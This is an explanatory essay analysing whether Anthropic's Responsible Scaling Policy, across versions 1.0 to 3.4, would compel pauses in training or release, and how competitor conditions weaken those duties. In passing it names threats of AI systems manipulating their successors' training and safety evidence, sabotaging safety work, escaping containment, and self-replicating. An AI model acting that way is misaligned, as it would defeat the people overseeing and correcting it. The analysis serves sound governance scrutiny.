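# Whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy Would Stop Anthropic

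## What the policy is and what counts as stopping

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It makes Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions, write computer programs and carry out tasks for users. The Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk from those models. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses that term to cover existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the first version of the policy, issued in September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, issued in February 2026, replaced that promise with narrower commitments, some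 of which apply only if stated conditions about competitors hold.

The company makes its money by selling access to Claude, including through consumer subscriptions. Martin Cid Magazine reported that much of its growth has come from businesses and developers who build on the model through its programming tools. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. According to the incorporation papers quoted in Willison (2026), that purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, describes the initial public offering as the largest on record, with proceeds of $81 billion.

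### From pretraining to release

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model, in which it learns general patterns from a very large amount of data. This can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in an interview covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Pretraining produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes information. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, without any filters the company has added to its product.

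Developers make this raw model usable by fine-tuning it on narrower material and applying reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and trains it to give more of the kinds that score well. Anthropic's own staff and outside groups then test the model for safety.

Anthropic's employees can use a finished model before any customer sees it. They use it to write code and do research, including research on its successor. Anthropic can also share a model with a limited set of vetted users before general release. General release means opening the model to ordinary customers, through the Claude.ai website or the interface that developers use to connect their own software to it.

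### If a model can do this, then these protections

An AI safety policy has to address dangers that do not exist yet and may arrive quickly. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) describes its original approach as "conditional, or if-then, commitments". The company would name a dangerous ability in advance, test for it, and have to strengthen its protections once a model had it, rather than slow down on general grounds.

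The design is clearest in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of ability, fixed beforehand, at which the existing protections become inadequate. A model crosses one of these thresholds if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. One example would be a biology graduate with money, a year to spare and no specialist training who wants to produce a pathogen. The test compares what this person could achieve with full access to the model to what they could have achieved with the online resources of 2023. The fixed baseline matters because, if the comparison were with rival AI models on sale today, every new model could look like a small addition to an existing danger.

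The "then" is a set of required safeguards, which Anthropic grouped into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the default for all its models. The weapons threshold required ASL-3, which consists of a deployment standard and a security standard. The biology graduate might trick the product into helping him, so the deployment standard requires layers of defence that hold up under persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic's main tool for this is a set of classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. He might also get hold of a stolen copy with no screening, so the security standard is meant to keep the model's weights from criminal hackers, terrorist groups and corporate spies. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic.

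Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to show that a model was well short of the threshold or else act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and by February 2026 it was describing a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Applying the policy's if-then rule therefore requires someone to judge whether the condition has been met.

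Four parties take part in those judgements. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly give final approval to the company's risk assessments and to the training and release plans that follow from them. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, also implements the policy and decides what its unclear passages mean. The board of directors approves changes to the policy, with advice from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and have powers over the choice of its directors.

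Version 3 kept the thresholds but loosened what Anthropic commits to do when a model reaches them. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do. It now also publishes a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to meeting alone. The term ASL now refers only to protections already in use. For more capable future models, Anthropic no longer lists controls in advance, which it found too rigid, and instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained.

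Several of the promises in version 3 depend on another threshold, which concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of such automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. Version 3 uses the term "highly capable" for a model that Anthropic judges to be over this threshold.

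### Four ways to stop

"Anthropic has paused" could mean any of four decisions, which differ a good deal in what Anthropic gives up and what they prevent.

The company can decline to start a pretraining run, as it did when it moved its next one from November 2026 to January. For that model, this is the most thorough protection available, because there are no weights to steal and nothing for customers or employees to use. It does nothing about the models the company already has. The company mostly loses time, since every later stage is delayed too. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But existing products continue to sell, and the chips and researchers can presumably do other work in the meantime. The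 financial loss comes later, if a rival's next model is better.

Halting a run midway protects less than never starting it, because the partly trained model is already on the company's servers and may already be capable of harm. But the company can measure the model as it trains, whereas a decision not to start rests on a forecast. Version 2.2 relied on such measurements. Anthropic committed to compare any model in pretraining with the one that had triggered the ASL-3 security standard, and to pause if the new model was at least as capable and the security was not yet in place. Halting midway has a more immediate cost than not starting, since it interrupts work for which a large cluster of chips was reserved. Anthropic can also halt training after pretraining, which costs less but leaves the pretrained weights in storage.

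By the time Anthropic withholds a finished model from release, it has already spent most of the money, on training. It also forgoes the sales, and each week of delay gives competitors time to catch up. Withholding the model protects against misuse by the public, including the biology graduate, but not against theft or anything the model might do inside Anthropic. It also does little to slow research, because employees can still use the model to build the next one. Withdrawing a model already on sale is the same step taken later, and it is harder on customers who have built products around the model. Version 2.2 reserved withdrawal for cases where quicker fixes failed, and also provided for deleting a model's weights if the company could not secure them. Anthropic expected to need such measures rarely.

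The remaining restrictions are on use inside the company, which customers don't notice. Anthropic acknowledges that an AI system working throughout an AI laboratory would have the opportunity to manipulate how its successors are trained and the evidence about whether they are safe. To reduce this danger, Anthropic can keep the model off sensitive work or delay its use. It has delayed the full internal deployment of one advanced model to allow more testing and monitoring, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. It has also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained AI in research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

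A laboratory that depends on its newest model to build the next one loses more research speed by restricting its internal use than it would have a few years ago. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI reported the estimate, along with the researchers' view that help from AI explained much of the difference.

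Under version 2.2, Anthropic considered meeting the ASL-3 security standard enough for training to continue, even if it had not met the deployment standard. So if the classifiers against the biology graduate had not been ready, the company could have delayed the launch, secured the weights and kept training larger models. This makes some sense, because a model can't coach people who have no access to it. But a reader who took the promised "pause" to mean that development stops would have been wrong about the most likely case, a late launch. The confusion was still there on 30 November 2026, when one news headline had Anthropic delaying the training of a model and another had it pausing the release of models, though both were reporting the same essay by Amodei.

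### When a halt is the policy's doing

The policy stops Anthropic only if the company halts when it would otherwise have continued, and does so because of the policy.

Suppose a new model crosses the weapons threshold in March, its launch is planned for April, and the classifiers will not be ready until May. If Anthropic waits until May because the policy forbids an earlier launch, the policy has stopped it for a month. If a shortage of chips to serve customers would have delayed the launch until June anyway, the policy has stopped nothing, though the company can truthfully report that it complied. If Amodei postpones the launch because the test results frighten him, and would have done so without the policy, his judgement caused the delay.

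This last case is a discretionary pause, one that leadership chooses without any clause requiring it. Such a pause may protect the public as well as a compulsory one. It is weak evidence about the policy, though, because it doesn't show that the policy would stop leaders who wanted to continue.

In April 2026, in its log of policy updates, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenit thinks fit, even where the policy does not require it. The current text goes a little further: in such cases the company will "strongly consider" pausing, though it is not bound to pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", then adds that if Anthropic ever stopped believing AI could be built safely, "we would stop". This statement of intent from the man currently in charge may well be sincere,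 but a successor could drop it without amending the policy. He also describes the pretraining delay as a discretionary choice. In the paragraph that StanislavKrym quotes, he writes that the company "recently decided" to require a higher standard, and he mentions no clause of the policy.

The test is hard to apply from outside Anthropic. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the commentator's newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for that training run or will see the day it begins. It does accept that the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That disclosure is decent evidence of a halt, but it doesn't establish the reason. To credit the policy, one would also want a clause that applied, a finding by Anthropic that the clause's condition had been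 met, and some sign that the company had planned to go ahead.

This test is strict and can undercount what the policy achieves. Anthropic calls the policy a "forcing function", meaning that staff will build safeguards in time if they know a launch depends on them, and it credits the ASL-3 requirement with pushing it to develop better classifiers. If that is right, the policy changed the company's behaviour without stopping it, and the absence of compulsory pauses might reflect good preparation as easily as an ineffective rule. Version 2.2 also obliged the company to prepare its staff for possible pauses, and leaders used to that idea may find it easier to choose one later. But we can't infer from either effect what the company would do if the safeguards were late and it wanted to launch.

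## What the pause commitment said in each version

Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and what it promised to do when safeguards are late depends on the wording of each. The verbs are a fair guide to how tightly a version binds the company. "Will" and "commits to" create a duty, though a self-imposed one, while "expect", "aim" and "would consider" express intentions, and "may" gives permission. The conditions matter just as much, because a strict duty that applies only in unusual circumstances may never lead to a pause.

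This section applies each version of the policy to the same hypothetical case. Anthropic has finished a model that crosses the weapons threshold. The classifiers are ready, but the security upgrade meant to protect the model's weights is three months late, and Anthropic is already pretraining a larger model.

### Version 1.0: a pause ahead of the danger

Anthropic made the commitment twice in its 2023 policy. It first said that following its scheme of safety levels "implies" a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build stronger models faster than it could meet the safety procedures for them. Two pages later, it committed directly to "pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures" it had in place.

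Both passages impose duties, and the second makes clear that the "and/or" in the first does not let Anthropic simply choose to delay a launch and carry on training. Containment measures address the dangers of merely possessing a model, such as theft of its weights or its escape during internal use, and training has to stop if they are late. Late deployment measures delay only the release. Anthropic also defined "scaling" to include better algorithms as well as more computing power, so a pause would have barred it from making its models stronger with the same chips.

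To stop before reaching the dangerous level, Anthropic had to know how far away that level was. Version 1.0 called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" to allow for error. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. The company had therefore made a firm written commitment to stop early without yet being able to measure when that would be.

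Two other triggers in version 1.0 did not last. A model needed ASL-3 protections if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks chosen to show early signs of self-replication, the ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic also promised to define its tests for the next level, ASL-4, before training past the point where a model triggered ASL-3. If it had not defined those tests by then, it would have had to stop training even with perfect security.

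The old policy also covered models found after release to be more capable than tests had shown. According to a clause quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong post, Anthropic would immediately stop offering such a model to new customers and check whether existing uses posed a serious risk. The later arrangement seems slightly worse, according to the post.

Anthropic could resume paused training only once its security was good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights and that even states could not do so without significant expense. It could release a model only if thorough red-teaming, in which testers attack the model as an adversary would, found no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic expected these conditions to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two and to need substantial investment and planning.

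If the security upgrade were late, version 1.0 would require Anthropic to stop training the larger model before it reached the ASL-3 level and not resume until the upgrade was done.

### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: quick fixes first

Version 2.0 included a section titled "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", which covered cases where a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that are not ready. Anthropic kept the section in versions 2.1 and 2.2, and the change log lists no changes to it. Anthropic also stated the general duty in the summary of version 2.1, saying it would "act promptly" to reduce interim risk to an acceptable level.

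In version 2.2, the steps begin with interim measures. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "may approve" these, but do not have to, if the measures give the same assurance as the missing safeguard and are faster or simpler to put in place. The company might block certain answers, send biology questions to a weaker model, or keep the model's weights on an isolated network used only for that purpose. If several measures would be safe enough, Anthropic commits to choosing the one that changes least for customers. The two executives share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but do not need either body's consent.

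The language is mandatory only when interim measures cannot adequately reduce the risk. Anthropic "will" then replace the model with a less capable one or, if the problem is security, delete the weights.

Anthropic has a separate duty to pause training if a model in pretraining becomes as capable as the one that needs ASL-3 security. This duty comes last in the list, but it does not depend on the earlier steps having failed. Anthropic says "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" and until it has established that this standard is enough for the new model.

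A stop therefore became mandatory for a product on sale at the second step, once interim measures had proved inadequate, and for training when the new model matched the old one in "effective compute". This measure counts improvements in algorithms as well as raw computing power, based on how much more computation the old model would have needed to perform as well as the new one.

In the example, Anthropic could put the finished model's weights on an isolated network and sell access to the model, if the two executives judged the arrangement equivalent to the full standard. It could also keep training the larger model until that model matched the finished one. If that took two months, the compulsory pause would last one month, although the upgrade was three months late. Even that month is open to argument, because an isolated network that gives "the same level of assurance" might seem enough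 to justify resuming. Read literally, the clause requires the standard itself, but version 2.2 lets the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive resolve unintended ambiguities.

The trigger was tighter than in version 1.0 in one respect, since a model now counted as over a threshold if Anthropic could not show that it was safely below it. The trigger was looser in other respects. Version 2.0 turned the self-replication trigger into a checkpoint that called for more testing but did not automatically require stronger safeguards. Version 2.1 dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance, which Anthropic now considered needlessly complex. It kept a related duty to describe the safeguards for any threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

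The conditions for ending a pause became easier to meet. ASL-3 security no longer had to make theft expensive for a state that specifically targeted Anthropic. Version 2.2 also no longer required security against employees who could get access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic's reason was that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal trick for bypassing the safeguards was more likely to lead to this than theft. Red-teaming now had to show only that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get seriously dangerous help consistently, rather than find no risk of catastrophe. The newer conditions may well be more realistic, since no amount of testing can show that a risk is zero.

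Version 2.2 required Anthropic to write internal procedures for incidents, including a training pause after a model reached a threshold, and to run exercises to check that the procedures worked.

All of these steps were for ASL-3. Anthropic expected more dangerous models to need ASL-4, which it had not yet specified. If ASL-4 was late, the general rule would still have applied by implication, because it allowed Anthropic to deploy or even store a model only if the safeguards in place were adequate for it. But the policy set out no steps for following the rule in that case.

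### Version 3.0: the company's plans and everyone's recommendations

The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, removed the whole sequence: the sentence about pausing training, the duty to withdraw a model or delete its weights, and the requirement to rehearse. The only pause Anthropic mentions in version 3.0 is a hypothetical one in which a developer stops alone while others continue, which it says could make the world less safe. Anthropic also changed its general aim, from keeping risk below an acceptable level, as it had committed to do in version 2.2, to having the benefits of its models exceed their costs.

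A table with two sets of measures for each threshold replaces the required safeguards. One column lists Anthropic's own plans. The other lists its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally but offers to promote through its example, research and public policy work. The recommendations are worded as advice, such as "a frontier developer should make a strong argument" that its systems will not lead to catastrophe.

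The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself is clearest for models that could help well-resourced teams create new kinds of biological or chemical weapon. For the industry, it recommends protection that would probably have to reach security level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, and to share what it learns about the threat with policymakers. Under version 2.2, it expected the nearest equivalent threshold to require ASL-4 for both deployment and security. Anthropic had never written down what ASL-4 would involve, so the rewrite deleted no detailed safeguard, but it did remove the rule that Anthropic could not train such a model until it had described one.

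Anthropic has a longer plan for models that automate AI research, in which it promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour and an outside review of its findings. It does not promise anywhere in this column to delay a model if these measures are late.

It is hard to tell how firm the plans are. The column's heading, "our plan as a company", suggests intention, as does the introduction, which describes the plans as things Anthropic "expects" to achieve. But the entries mostly use "will", and a footnote calls them commitments, drawn from elsewhere in the policy and from associated documents. One of those documents is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic says are not hard commitments. For example, the policy says the company "will" do the ambitious security research, but that research was also a roadmap goal,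 and Anthropic could revise it as one.

The bigger change is in what Anthropic must do if it falls short. Under version 2.2, the company had to restrict a model if a required safeguard was missing. Under version 3.0, if its practices depart from those described in a Risk Report, it must either correct the deviation or track and report it. Risk Reports must also explain whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks. Version 3.0 does not explicitly require the company to stop if it concludes that they do not, though it would be strange to publish that conclusion and continue.

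Version 3.0 can still require Anthropic to delay a release, though only by implication. Anthropic "will maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that reach the basic weapons threshold, so launching such a model before its classifiers were ready would breach that commitment. Anthropic had already reached this level of protection, and version 3.0 has no equivalent requirement for training.

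The other mandatory stops are in Appendix A. In two situations defined partly by what competitors are doing, Anthropic "will delay AI development and deployment as needed". That wording covers more than version 2.2's training clause, which applied only to models at or above a stated level. But both situations involve a "highly capable" model, one over the threshold for automated AI research, so a dangerous weapons capability alone would not require a delay. In a third situation, where a competitor has adopted a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but "will not necessarily delay".

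In a 2026 version of the example, ASL-3 is already in place, and the late upgrade is the stronger security that the next weapons threshold seems to call for. Version 3.0 does not require Anthropic to stop training the larger model unless that model is also highly capable and one of the competitor conditions holds. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to assess the risk and decide whether to continue or wait.

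### Versions 3.1 to 3.4: "would strongly consider"

According to Anthropic's log, readers of the rewrite asked for clearer wording on two points, including whether the company could still pause when no clause required it. In April 2026, Anthropic added two sentences to Appendix A. It wrote that the listed commitments do not prevent it from refraining from training or deploying models in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even in cases the appendix does not cover.

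This second sentence is a weak statement of intent, because Anthropic intends only to consider a pause. "Strongly" suggests that Anthropic would consider the option seriously, but no event triggers that consideration, no one is assigned to carry it out, and no condition ends the pause that might result. The wording in the change log, that Anthropic "may consider pausing", is weaker still. Neither wording created a new freedom, since nothing in version 3.0 had forbidden a pause. The second sentence might still be useful to an employee who wanted to argue for one.

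Versions 3.2 and 3.3, from later that spring, did not change the pause wording. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, also kept that wording but changed the definition that the "will delay" clauses depend on.

Version 3.0 defined a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant doubling the rate of progress, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. For example, if AI systems normally became nine times better in a year, measured by effective compute, doubled progress would make them 81 times better (9 × 9) in a year. Version 3.1 also added an alternative test, which was whether the models could replace Anthropic's research staff.

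Version 3.1 compared progress with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 added a second comparison, with the fastest sustained pace Anthropic had observed before AI contributed much. Suppose other sources of progress slow down, so that the field would move at half its old speed without AI, and AI makes up the difference. Progress is then twice what it would otherwise have been, but no faster than before. This could have met the test in version 3.1, if the trend could lead to further acceleration, but it does not meet the test in version 3.4. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace is not good evidence of that. This is a sensible account of what the company wants to measure, but the change also means that the duty to delay, though worded the same, covers fewer situations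 than it did in April.

### The versions side by side

The table lists the mandatory stops and the kind of verb the policy uses for each. It leaves out the release delay that every version from 3.0 on implies when ASL-3 protections are missing.

| Version | What triggers a stop | What must stop | Who decides | What ends it | Force of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Capability is about to outrun the safety measures for its level | Training if containment is late; release if deployment measures are late | Anthropic, using tests specified in advance | Meeting the measures for that level | "Commit to pause": duty |
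| 2.0 (October 2024) | A model needs ASL-3 safeguards that are not ready | Use or storage of the model, if interim measures fail; training of any model that matches it, if ASL-3 security is missing | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | ASL-3 deployment standard for release; ASL-3 security standard for training | "Will pause": duty. "May approve" interim measures: permission |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | As in 2.0, with more detailed thresholds | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0 |
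| 2.2 (May 2025) | As in 2.1 | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0, but security need not cover sophisticated insiders | As in 2.0 |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A highly capable model, plus a stated position of competitors | Development and deployment, "as needed" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A strong safety argument or loss of a significant lead; in the other case, matching competitors' safety | "Will delay": duty, under conditions |
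| 3.1 (April 2026) | As in 3.0, with "highly capable" redefined | As in 3.0; nothing in other cases | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0; not stated for other cases | As in 3.0. "Would strongly consider" pausing in other cases: intention |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | As in 3.1 | As in 3.1 | As in 3.1 | As in 3.1 | As in 3.1 |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | As in 3.1 | As in 3.1 | As in 3.1 | As in 3.1 | As in 3.1 |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, with a narrower test for accelerating progress | As in 3.1 | As in 3.1 | As in 3.1 | As in 3.1 |

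## What the policy allows when competitors do not stop

A promise to pause hurts a company most when its rivals continue, and every version of the policy has addressed that case. The 2023 version included a narrow exception for rogue states. Anthropic later widened the exception to cover ordinary competitors, and in 2026 it restructured the policy around this problem.

### From rogue states to ordinary rivals

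In version 1.0, Anthropic said it could "envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency. Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped that actor. AI also had to be useful in stopping the actor. Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. A rival company with a good model and poor security would not fit this description.

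Anthropic also rejected competitors' behaviour as an excuse, in a footnote on how it measured danger. A model could drop to a lower safety level if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find. But Anthropic would not count information that had become easier to find because of other companies' language models. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and added that if other models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

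According to GovAI, the second version of the policy broadened the exception. In version 2.2, the exception is in a footnote to the clause on policy changes. It covers a case where another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without safeguards equivalent to Anthropic's, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic says it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because Anthropic itself would add little to the risk.

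The other developer no longer had to be a bad actor, and catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. A large American company with a dangerous model and weak security could be enough to excuse Anthropic from its own safeguards. The hardest question is how much risk Anthropic's model would add, and Anthropic assumed the amount would be small without promising to show this case by case. This assumption fits poorly with the rest of version 2.2, which uses a fixed 2023 baseline so that a rival's model can't make Anthropic's look less dangerous. A rival's model could still excuse Anthropic from guarding against that danger.

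To use the exception, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate that risk down to an acceptable level. Neither duty would have made anyone safer on the day Anthropic lowered its safeguards, though both would have made it awkward to lower them quietly. Because the footnote is attached to the clause on policy changes, Anthropic would presumably also have had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, get the board's approval, and publish the revised policy before the change took effect.

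GovAI concludes that the footnote made all of Anthropic's commitments "conditional in principle". Many people still thought the pause commitment was binding, and GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting them. GovAI cites the footnote as one reason it was less worried than others about the 2026 rewrite. Its reading seems fair for version 2, but the 2023 exception was so narrow that the original promise was close to unconditional with respect to commercial rivals.

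Version 3 reverses the default. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt more if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. If nobody could agree, the strict rule in version 2.2 would have stayed in force until the board changed it, but under version 3 Anthropic has no duty to delay until someone establishes that the conditions for a delay hold.

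### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Those conditions are in Appendix A. The table sets out the three scenarios in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. "Highly capable" again means over the threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | Evidence required | What Anthropic must do | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, with "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | When it has that argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
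| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that all competitors who have, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make such an argument | Delay development and deployment as needed until its own protections match or exceed theirs, as far as it can tell | When it matches them; presumably also if one of them stops qualifying |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything | Not stated |

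When Anthropic is in the lead, the duty to delay is harder to start than to end. The duty starts only with clear evidence about every competitor, but it ends once Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant. Anthropic does not define "soon" or "significant" numerically.

A delay also shrinks the lead that justifies it. Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead and regards a lead of under three months as insignificant. If its rivals keep their pace, its duty to delay would lapse after two months, even if the safety work needs four. Amodei has said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the duty might last only weeks or never begin.

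The scenario with careful competitors is weak for a different reason, because it applies only if all of them have strong protections. If four rivals have excellent protections and a fifth has poor ones, Anthropic does not have to delay, even though four companies have shown that the protections are achievable. The scenario also requires strong evidence about other companies' security, which they have good reason to keep confidential. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

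One advantage of this design is that a group of rivals could hold Anthropic to a high standard by proving that they met it themselves. Anthropic hopes that developers will invest in visible demonstrations of safety, and that commitments like these will help avoid an inadvertent race to the bottom. But the design works only if every serious competitor takes part.

The scenario in which a competitor has a better safeguard also covers less capable models. If a competitor published a cheaper and more reliable classifier against weapons requests, Anthropic would have to try to match it, but could keep training and selling its models in the meantime.

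That leaves a close race in which at least one serious rival is careless. Anthropic has no clear lead, so the first row of the table doesn't apply. Not all of its competitors can show that they have contained the risk, so the second row doesn't either. Nothing in Appendix A then requires Anthropic to delay, however dangerous its own model is. The result is the same if Anthropic can't tell how close its rivals are or how careful they have been. The policy now states that Anthropic may still choose to pause.

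It is unclear whether any of this has come up in practice. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, a short AI-written item dated 19 November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. That part could as easily be an extra risk analysis as a duty to delay, and the item does not establish that Anthropic had declared a model highly capable.

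### The marginal risk argument

The gap in Appendix A is deliberate. Anthropic thinks pausing alone in a close race could do more harm than good, partly because of the marginal risk argument, which holds that going ahead adds little danger because other developers' systems pose it anyway. Anthropic defines marginal risk by comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

Suppose five developers each add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, for a total of ten. Each can truthfully say that if it alone stopped, eight points would remain. If all five continue for this reason, the total stays at ten, even though they might well have agreed that ten was far too high.

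The reasoning is weaker than it looks even for a single developer. Anthropic's two points of risk look small next to the others' eight, but stopping would make the world two points safer whether the others contributed eight or none. A company that would not impose a two-point risk if it had no competitors needs some further reason to impose it when it has four.

The dangers from different developers' models can overlap. If a rival already sells an unguarded model that would coach a biology graduate who wants to make a pathogen, withdrawing Claude may achieve very little, because he will use the rival's model. Suppose the first unguarded model creates ten points of risk and each additional one adds almost nothing. Anthropic's addition is then close to zero. But if all five developers have unguarded models, each can say that its own model adds almost nothing, and none of them appears responsible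 for the ten points.

The amount of overlap between the dangers depends on the threat. A model that sabotages safety work inside Anthropic is a separate hazard from a rival's model that does the same elsewhere, so the total risk is closer to the sum of the two. The overlap also shrinks when Anthropic's model is the more capable one, since the graduate could then learn things from it that he couldn't learn from the rival's. The marginal risk argument is therefore strongest for misuse of a model that is no better than those already on sale, and much less convincing for the most advanced model in the world, which is the kind a pause would most often affect.

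### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic makes a better argument in the introduction to version 3 than the one based on its share of the risk. It says that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful ones could no longer study safety or serve the public good as they do now. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. If the prediction is right, pausing alone might raise the total risk even though it would remove Anthropic's share.

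Rivals might not carry on if Anthropic paused. GovAI suggests that a pause under the old policy would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. Nobody knows how likely that was, but the argument for continuing has to assume that it was unlikely.

The case against a lone pause also requires that the lead pass to someone less careful. Whoever is next in line may be reckless or nearly as cautious as Anthropic. Amodei rejects a general halt, arguing that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. That would also be a strong reason against a lone pause if such a state were only weeks behind. If the closest rivals are American companies, they would be the first to benefit from a short delay, so the case would depend on how careful they are.

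A pause could also reduce Anthropic's influence on other companies. Amodei's theory is that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Other companies then become more interested in that practice, he says, "almost without fail". This is his own account, and he doesn't quantify the effect. He says the process also works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead, so Anthropic would keep some influence even if it lost the lead by pausing.

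On the additive example's rough numbers, Anthropic's pause removes two points. The total rises only if losing Anthropic's good influence makes the other four developers more than two points more dangerous together, or an average of more than half a point each. But a pause could also make rivals less dangerous by easing the pressure to hurry. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If that pressure adds 0.2 points per rival, then Anthropic's good influence has to reduce the danger by more than 0.7 points per rival for a pause to do net harm.

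These figures are invented, and the true ones could be higher or lower. But they show that "others will continue" is not sufficient. Anthropic also has to believe that its presence at the front makes its competitors considerably safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs. The claim about influence has better support, since Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind and, by GovAI's count, 11 others followed. But evidence is lacking that the influence is large enough, and that it would disappear during a pause of a few months. Anthropic's argument seems much stronger against a pause of several years.

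### Extra approval when the argument decides the matter

Anthropic has put some checks on its use of marginal risk. Under version 3.4, it must acknowledge in its Risk Reports when it views a model as posing significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's share of the total risk is limited. If Anthropic judges the risk across the industry to be high and justifies going ahead partly by a marginal comparison, it must also say what it knows about competitors' capabilities and protections, how the comparison affected its conclusion, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

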